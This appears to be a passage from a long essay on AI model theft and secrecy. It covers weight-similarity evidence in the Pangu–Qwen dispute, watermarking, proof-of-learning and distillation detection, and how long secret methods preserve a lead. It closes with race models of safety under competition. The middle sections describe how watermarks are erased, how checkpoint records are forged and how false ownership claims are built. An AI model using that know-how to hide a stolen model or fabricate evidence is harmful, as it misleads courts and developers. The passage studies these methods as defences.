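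The alleged method was "upcycling", in which a developer copies an existing model's weights into a larger model and continues training. Yoon and colleagues reported correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for the four attention curves, with an average of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found a similar resemblance between an older Qwen model and one that its developers had openly upcycled from it.

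The accusers also had evidence from outside the weights. Zhang (2025) reported for TMTPost that Huawei's published code contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". A former Huawei employee claimed that Pangu had reused parts of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab admitted using some open-source code but said it had followed the licences and marked the code properly. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

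Huawei's explanation of the copyright notice was reasonable, because open-source licences usually require anyone who reuses code to keep such notices. The notice shows that Huawei used Qwen's code, but not that it used Qwen's weights. The correlation was also weaker evidence than it looked, because unrelated models can score highly on the same measure.

The stronger evidence came in August 2025, when Ruichong Zhang compared the models in a different way. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers. Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that Pangu and Qwen had in common and calculated the rotation that best turned one model's lists into the other's. For unrelated models this rotation should look random. For Pangu and Qwen it was close to a simple reordering of the numbers in each list. Zhang gave the rotation a score *c* for how close it was, and estimated the p-value as

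p ≈ n! · exp(−c² / 2)

where *n* is the length of each list. The score was 3,862, and the estimated p-value was 10⁻³²²²³⁷³.

Zhang warned that this number is too extreme, because models store their weights with limited precision and rounding errors could in a bad case halve *c*. Even then, with *n* at 5,120, as in Qwen, the p-value would be below 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰, too small for chance to be a serious explanation. The method also found no link between Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, so it doesn't flag every pair.

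The comparison gives the same result in either direction, so it can't show which model was copied. Zhang relied on the release dates to determine that, since Qwen2.5-14B came out about nine months before Pangu. He concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights, and the evidence seems strong enough to support this.

Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone modify it and sell the result if they keep the notices, so the dispute was mostly about whether Huawei had been honest about how it built its model. No court seems to have ruled on it.

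### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden mark that a developer puts into a model on purpose. One kind needs only an ordinary customer's access to the suspect's model:

1. The developer makes up pairs of random strings, such as the question "396f4b37" and the answer "586a99".
2. It mixes these pairs into the training data until the model memorises them.
3. It publishes a dated hash commitment to the pairs and the model.
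4. If it later suspects a rival, it sends the questions to the rival's model and counts the correct answers.

A model that had never seen the pairs would have about a 1 in 17 million chance of guessing an answer of six such characters. Zhang cites a case in which rare knowledge served the same purpose. People identified Llama3-V as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM because it could read ancient inscriptions that MiniCPM's developers had used in training.

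A developer can also put the mark in the weights. It chooses a secret list of multipliers for each bit of a message, and adjusts training so that multiplying the weights by a bit's list and adding up the results gives a positive total for a 1 and a negative total for a 0. Anyone with the weights and the secret lists can read the message. However, *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves this type of mark out of its analysis because earlier research had shown that thieves could defeat it.

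Fine-tuning can erase watermarks, and a thief who runs a copied model as a service can refuse questions that look like gibberish. Merging, which usually means averaging the weights of several models, can also weaken a mark. Cong and colleagues found in 2024 that merging removed one type of watermark but not planted questions and answers. Distillation removes planted questions almost automatically, because the distiller doesn't know them and so never collects their answers.

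### False accusations

The accuser may also cheat. If a developer could announce its watermark after a rival's model came out, it could search that model for strange answers and claim to have planted them. A dated commitment prevents this. Liu and colleagues describe a procedure in which a judge checks that the accuser committed to its watermark and its own model before the rival committed to its model, and that both models give the secret answers.

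Liu and colleagues found a way to cheat that this doesn't prevent. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. These changes often fool other models trained for the same task too. A dishonest accuser can exploit this in image recognition:

1. It changes a set of images until its own models all give the same wrong labels.
2. It registers the images and labels as its watermark, with a valid timestamp.
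3. It waits for a competitor to release an honest model, which makes many of the same mistakes.
4. It presents those mistakes to a judge as proof of theft.

The accuser needs training data similar to the competitor's but does not need access to the competitor's model, which may not exist yet. The attack worked against every ownership scheme the team tested and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

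A judge can make such claims harder by requiring the suspect's model to give more of the secret answers, but a real thief who has slightly altered the copy may then escape. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by testing both independent models and known copies. The judge has to do this before seeing any claim.

An accuser who chooses the inputs can make unrelated language models appear to have matching fingerprints. *SELF* (2025) describes a search for inputs that made the unrelated models Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 look alike under a fingerprint called HuRef. *FIT-Print* (2025) also reports successful false claims of copying against several fingerprinting methods.

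A court could reduce the problem by choosing the inputs itself, or by accepting only watermarks that a public procedure generated at random. An independent model would be unlikely to answer "586a99" to a meaningless question. But an accuser could still publish the question-answer pairs on web pages and wait for competitors to collect them as training data.

Independence tests are less exposed to this trick, but they can't show which of two related models came first. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model, commit to its hash and accuse the real owner. The owner can refute the accusation with an earlier commitment to its own weights. Without one, it needs some other record of having done the work.

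### Records of the training run

In 2021, researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere proposed a record of this kind, which they called proof-of-learning. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights as a checkpoint. It also records the settings and which data it used between checkpoints.
2. It publishes a dated hash of each checkpoint.
3. In a dispute, it gives the record to an examiner, who chooses some of the intervals.
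4. The examiner repeats the training from the start of each chosen interval and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint.

A thief who stole only the finished weights has no earlier checkpoints to show. The owner needs nothing from the suspect, but it has to give an outsider its weights, data and methods, which are the secrets it was trying to protect. The checkpoints can also take up a lot of storage, since a thousand checkpoints of a model with 2.8 terabytes of weights would total 2.8 petabytes.

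The examiner has to accept a near match, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. In 2022, researchers at Zhejiang University showed how a thief could exploit this tolerance. The thief invents checkpoints between a random start and the stolen weights, then alters the training data slightly so that each checkpoint appears to lead to the next. This took less computation than honest training. A forger still can't backdate the hashes, so an owner that committed to its checkpoints during training has a good defence.

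An accused developer can use the same record to clear itself. Huawei could have let an independent examiner compare Pangu's earliest checkpoints with Qwen's weights. The examiner would also need to check that the first checkpoint's weights were random, because a training record can begin with someone else's model.

A developer can also use a record of the order of its training data to test whether another model is a copy. Language models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on this tendency that doesn't require access to the suspect model's weights. The developer shuffles its data randomly before training. Later it measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage and checks whether this correlates with the passages' order. An independent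 model could match a random order only by chance. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. However, the test can be expensive, and developers may not want to reveal their training data.

### Distillation and stolen ideas

Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent of its teacher if its training started from its own random weights, so their tests would not identify such a model as a copy.

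To catch distillation, a developer can watermark its answers. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, with a different division after each token, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up the same preference. If the student writes *n* tokens and *g* of them are green, the developer calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, *z* is 4. Chance alone would produce a score that high about once in 30,000 tests. Researchers at Meta found in 2024 that they could detect training on a teacher's watermarked answers even when those answers made up only 5% of the student's training text. But the test works only if the teacher's owner was already watermarking its answers, and a distiller can try to remove the watermark by having another model rephrase them.

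A stronger mark is easier to detect but affects the answers more. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) studied this trade-off with small image models, and could identify students reliably only when the mark was strong enough. Another scheme deliberately gives wrong answers to a few customer queries, which a student then memorises, but honest customers would also get some of these wrong answers.

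The account records behind Anthropic's 2026 accusations can show who collected the answers. An accuser would need a surviving watermark or the rival's training records to show that a particular model was trained on those answers, so accusers can prove distillation only in some cases.

A stolen idea is much harder to trace. If an engineer brings a rival a better way to filter training data, the rival can apply it to its own data and train a new model from its own random starting weights. An independence test would correctly show that the two models' weights are unrelated, and there would be no watermark. The accuser would need emails, copied files, testimony or a suspiciously sudden change in the rival's experiments. A rival that can't produce dated records of its own work looks more suspicious, but it may just have kept poor notes.

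## How long secrecy preserves a lead, and what it does to competition

Because a stolen idea is so hard to trace, the value of a secret depends mostly on how soon rivals would catch up anyway.

### What a secret is worth in months

Rivals improve even without leaks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. Suppose two developers could each train a certain model for $100 million in January, and one then discovers a technique that halves the cost and keeps it secret. If the other finds different improvements at the historical rate, its cost will fall to $50 million in September, so the secret gives the first developer a lead of about eight months.

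In general, if better methods halve the cost every *h* months, a secret that divides the cost by *k* is worth this many months:

T = h · log₂(k)

If the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months, a secret that makes training ten times cheaper gives a lead of about 27 months, and one that saves 10% gives a lead of about five weeks.

*T* is the size of the lead, not how long it lasts. The first developer presumably keeps improving too, so by September it needs only $25 million. It stays eight months ahead until the other developer learns the trick or a better technique makes it obsolete.

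Rivals can also make up for a worse method with more computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, total growth is about fifteenfold a year, which means doubling about every three months. If both developers expand at that rate, the one with the secret stays roughly three months ahead. The same secret method therefore gives an eight-month lead to a developer that wants to make a fixed product cheaply, but only about a three-month lead to one competing to have the best model.

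Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a gain of about threefold a year from the prices of running open models on standard tests, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. It excluded closed models to limit the effect of competition on prices. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of only 1.6-fold a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 16- to 60-fold a year.

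| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Worth of a secret that halves training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training efficiency at a fixed amount of data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Computing power needed for a fixed result, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | About 3× | 8 months |
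| MIRI | Least computing power any model has yet used to reach a given level | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it measures catching up. The developer of the cheapest model to reach a given level of performance may have used the outputs or published methods of the stronger models that reached it first. A secret therefore probably delays a rival less when the rival only wants to match an existing product than when it is trying to get ahead.

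The average rate of progress is also a poor guide to the value of any single insight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more computation in larger training runs, so they are worth most to the developers with the most computing power.

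Google's researchers published both ideas. The eight-month figure therefore reflects a field that shared its best work, and frontier developers have largely stopped doing so. If each developer has to make its own discoveries, rivals may improve more slowly and secrets may last longer than the historical rate implies.

Most known rediscoveries were quick. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Outsiders rediscovered Google's hidden quantum circuits in two months. But in all these cases, outsiders knew that a solution existed. A training trick that nobody outside the company has heard of may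 stay secret much longer, and it won't appear among the known cases because outsiders don't know it exists.

### How far behind the rivals are

The leading American companies are close together. On the index that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 159, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Chinese models and open-weight models, which are often the same models, are further behind. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could now reach nine months.

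| Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, overall (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese and American models (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | About 8 months | April 2026 |
| Chinese and Western models (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months | Late 2026 |

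A single release can make these figures look wrong for a while. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and Axios said China had "erased" America's lead. By September, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth. It was also weaker at hacking than its rank suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

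Converting a gap in scores into months is also inexact. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. It also says the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains one source of such disagreements. A follower's score usually falls between those of two earlier frontier models, and the lag depends on which one the analyst counts from. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines, though these can hide a sudden change.

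All these comparisons date a model from its release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead.

### Why they are not further behind

Epoch AI's newsletter describes three ways a company with less computing power can keep up. It can find improvements faster than the leaders, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs, but only the first could put it ahead. Methods spread through papers, gossip, staff who change jobs, and outsiders who work out what a company must have done. ChinaTalk adds two other routes, theft and waiting. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months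 later.

The most specific estimate of how much each cause contributes comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. ChinaTalk reports its reasoning:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, this should give them a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, an estimate based on limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

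Sixteenfold is four doublings, so IFP counts a little over three months for each, close to the rate worked out above. The last step is weaker. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5, almost exactly the measured gap, so there is nothing left for papers, staff moves, theft or Chinese developers' own discoveries to explain. If ChinaTalk is right that the true gap is about two months wider, the total catch-up is only about four months, less than IFP attributes to distillation alone. But ChinaTalk also thinks that China gains more than 6.5 months from American advances, because distillation is only one of the channels, so these figures can't all be right.

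Some of China's catching up clearly comes from its own research. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin. Many of them work in the US, however. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get everything they needed by copying.

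A wider gap between US and Chinese models after autumn 2026 would not show how much distillation matters, because chip access and benchmark scoring changed at the same time as developers' defences. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new defences had reduced the data distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI said testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning had fallen from 54% to under 1%. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should now fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reports signs of this, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. But the US also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it lacks them. Artificial Analysis changed its scoring in the same period.

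Independent discovery and staff moves are even harder to measure. A developer can at least count suspicious accounts, but nobody records which ideas a researcher takes to a new job.

### Whether secrecy entrenches the leader

The case that secrecy entrenches the leading companies starts with computing power. AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, so a company with ten times as much can test many more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Secrecy adds to these advantages when followers publish their methods. OpenAI, for example, can read DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 without disclosing anything in return.

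The advantage could grow quickly if a developer's own AI speeds up its research. If rivals always learn the leader's methods four months late, then at the historical rate of progress the leader's methods are about 1.4 times as efficient as theirs. If AI triples the speed of the leader's research, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in those four months, and its methods are nearly three times as efficient as theirs.

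Faster progress at the frontier, whatever its cause, has already made the same lag in time a larger gap in capability. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length, and has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. A four-month lag used to mean a gap of 2 points and now means nearly 5.

A leader can also keep its best model private and use it for research, which prevents others from distilling it. In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Anthropic argues that the US could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Anthropic would benefit commercially from stopping both. But followers can also use AI in their research. CNAS (2026) cites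 MiniMax's claim that one of its models helped with its own training.

The opposing case is that leads erode faster than companies can profit from them. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that "the moat is shrinking", partly because so much progress now comes from further training and longer thinking after a model's first release. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the price of what a developer sells would fall to between a fifth and a third of its starting level over an eight-month lead. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year.

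A lead is also harder to keep when staff can leave for competitors, especially in California, which bans non-compete agreements. But researchers also leave competitors to join the leader, and the richest companies can usually outbid the rest.

Imitation seems to narrow a leader's margin without threatening its position. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one report that he wanted to avoid angering the White House and another that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. This fits the record so far, as every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

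Among the American companies, however, the leader changes often. Google took first place from OpenAI at the end of March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. So secrecy has not entrenched any single company. A small group does seem entrenched, but mainly by computing power, which a newcomer would lack even if every training recipe were public. AI-assisted research might let a company that pulled ahead turn a brief secret into a lasting lead.

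### What competition law lets rivals do together

American developers could protect their leads better if they cooperated, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, and arguments based on public safety tend not to succeed.

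The companies exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members have been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". A distiller banned by one company can therefore move to another, and small developers get no warning.

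Antitrust law is unclear as well as strict. In late 2024 the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and an official opinion on a particular plan often takes months. Company lawyers tend to say no in the meantime. Antitrust may not be the only reason for the silence, since these companies are also suing each other and hiring away each other's staff.

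Countering distillation could require developers to restrict access to their models as well as share data. If only one company limits a new model to trusted customers, distillers can use a rival's comparable model, so the restriction works only if all the leading developers adopt it. But an agreement among them to hold back products looks very much like an agreement to limit output. It would also keep the best models from ordinary customers and from start-ups that build on them, a harm that antitrust law exists to prevent.

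The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would protect companies that cooperate against six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by China. It would even cover coordinated delays, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. In court, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Just Security's article supports the bill, but its writers had developed an earlier proposal for such a bill at an institute that advised the sponsors.

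The article argues that guidance from regulators would not be enough, because it can't stop private lawsuits. Soon afterwards, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

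The subscribers have a difficult case, because companies may hold and voice the same opinion without having agreed on anything. Still, the suit gives company lawyers another reason for caution. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

### Know-how as a national asset

Governments increasingly treat AI methods as belonging to the country as well as the company. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules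 and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible because an export ban can't make a published method secret again. The controls would therefore matter most for methods that Chinese developers have not yet published. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

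The draft doesn't cover access to Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Foreign customers could therefore still use the models and distil them, as the ministry accuses American companies of doing.

The US has gone further in at least one case, placing export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, for 18 days, according to Just Security. A government that treats a model as a national asset can help the developer guard it, but can also decide who the developer may sell it to.

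## Whether secrecy makes a development race safer

A developer that fears a rival will overtake it may cut its safety testing short. If secrecy keeps the rival further behind, the developer can be more careful. This concern applies mainly to future systems so powerful that an accident with one could harm everyone.

That is an argument for hiding how a system works. Developers can also hide how capable it is, which changes what rivals believe about the race without slowing them down. Developers can do one without the other. Google hid its quantum circuits but proved how few qubits they needed. A company that sells access to a closed model lets anyone measure the model's abilities while keeping its weights and methods secret. A company with an unreleased model usually hides both.

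### How a lead can buy safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a simple mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
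- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake by cutting corners, but then it has to make up the whole lead that way, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. Winning like this is worth almost *s* − Δ. The laggard will therefore try to overtake if

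s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e

If the leader is ahead by Δ, it can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without provoking the laggard, and it can be completely safe if Δ is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If a thief passes the laggard enough secrets to halve the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The chance rises further if the theft also makes the two teams more hostile. If enmity rises to 0.8, for example, the leader's safety falls to 0.125 and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5%.

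In this model, nobody gains by finishing earlier than necessary, so the leader uses its entire lead for safety. A real company might prefer to use some of it to win customers or get further ahead. The formula shows how much safety a lead allows, but a leader may choose less.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

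| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When µ is larger, capability matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build advanced AI, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. They therefore concluded that more information can raise the risk. They thought teams were close to this state of ignorance in 2013, when researchers had little idea how hard advanced AI would be to build. A company can't recreate that ignorance by keeping secrets from its rivals, because it can test its own models.

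Secrecy between rivals can turn a race in which each team knows both teams' capabilities into one in which each knows only its own. The table shows that this can make the race safer or more dangerous. When capabilities are private, a strong team expects to win and stays fairly careful, so the danger comes mostly from races in which both teams are weak. A strong team will also take large risks if capabilities are public and it can see a rival close behind.

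Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. The team with the higher score no longer wins every time. If the two teams' scores are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first team wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting its precautions wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20.

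Making capabilities public has two opposite effects in this model. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, because both know the laggard is unlikely to win. If they discover they are close, they have a strong reason to cut corners, since a small improvement might settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high.

Luck matters so much because it changes how much close rivals gain by taking risks. When luck plays little part in a race, slightly less caution can turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. When luck plays a larger part, the same risk raises a team's chance of winning by only a few percentage points, so two teams that know they are level will both become much more careful. Teams that can't see each other's progress have to guess the gap between them, so luck affects their caution less.

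In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private knowledge becomes the safer option once *m* passes 6, but its advantage there can be tiny. For the same settings without any luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49.5% either way.

Nobody has measured how decisive the race between frontier developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one and everyone knows what to do next, which describes much of AI development. But first place has changed hands often among the American companies, and losing it for a few weeks has not ruined any of them. The race could become more decisive if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. For now, their model seems a weak reason to hide capabilities.

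Newer work also gives a reason to reveal capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a dangerous technology. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can be sure that the other hasn't sped up. In practice, developers' capabilities are neither fully private nor fully public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals learn what a company has built only when the company deploys it.

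Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built long-range missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the US had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 the US had more than 1,000. Because the real Soviet number had been secret, Khrushchev's bluff provoked the build-up it was meant to discourage. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because it worked quietly and its rivals didn't know how far it had got. The paper has only one case for each combination of large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so the cases show how the model might apply but don't test it.

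### An experiment on falling behind

These models assume that everyone calculates perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people actually behave. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race.

In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

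A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For example, a player in the 60% group who had chosen it in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players facing a 90% maximum to choose unsafe development less often than those facing 60%, and they expected a separate test of players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices.

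The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of making an unsafe choice next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead was to raise the odds of another.

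The experiment doesn't test secrecy, because all the players could see their opponent's progress, choices and accumulated risk. Hiding this information might stop people from copying unsafe behaviour, or it might lead them to assume the worst. A version in which only some pairs could see it would help settle this. Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas disasters in the race models hurt everyone.

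If laggards take more risks, a well-guarded lead could make the leader safer but its rivals more dangerous. Models differ on whether this happens. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the laggard becomes less safe when the lead shrinks. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and if theft halves the lead, that level halves too. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A bitter rival may see recklessness as its only chance of winning if it is far behind, but not if it is close.

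A reckless team that loses the race matters more if its system can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this possibility makes every team less careful, because a team's own precautions then remove only part of the danger. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, teams that don't know their capabilities choose only 55% as much safety as before. The assumption that losers also add to the risk seems closer to real AI development, in which the second and third companies also release powerful systems.

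### What to share and what to hide

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three people behind the original race model, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) that open publication would make a race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. A leader with close rivals may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer that stopped to do this work might lose the lead to a less careful one. The same could happen if the safe version of its AI ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe version.

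Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four months, and the leading American companies are even closer to one another. So existing secrecy has not given any of them a long enough lead for Bostrom's six-month pause, unless a company has an unreleased model far better than its rivals'.

Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. Outside researchers can find dangers that a company has missed. He thought outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because a company finds out quickly if its AI doesn't work but can fool itself for a long time about whether it is safe. Openness also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. If rivals expect to share in those benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to hurry.

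In the race model, that last effect is a reduction in enmity. The leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so halving enmity increases it as much as doubling the lead. If sharing secrets halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader would be as safe as before. Much of the disagreement about openness therefore depends on whether sharing makes rivals friendlier, and the lawsuits between companies over stolen secrets give little reason to expect that it does.

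Bostrom reached a different verdict for each kind of information:

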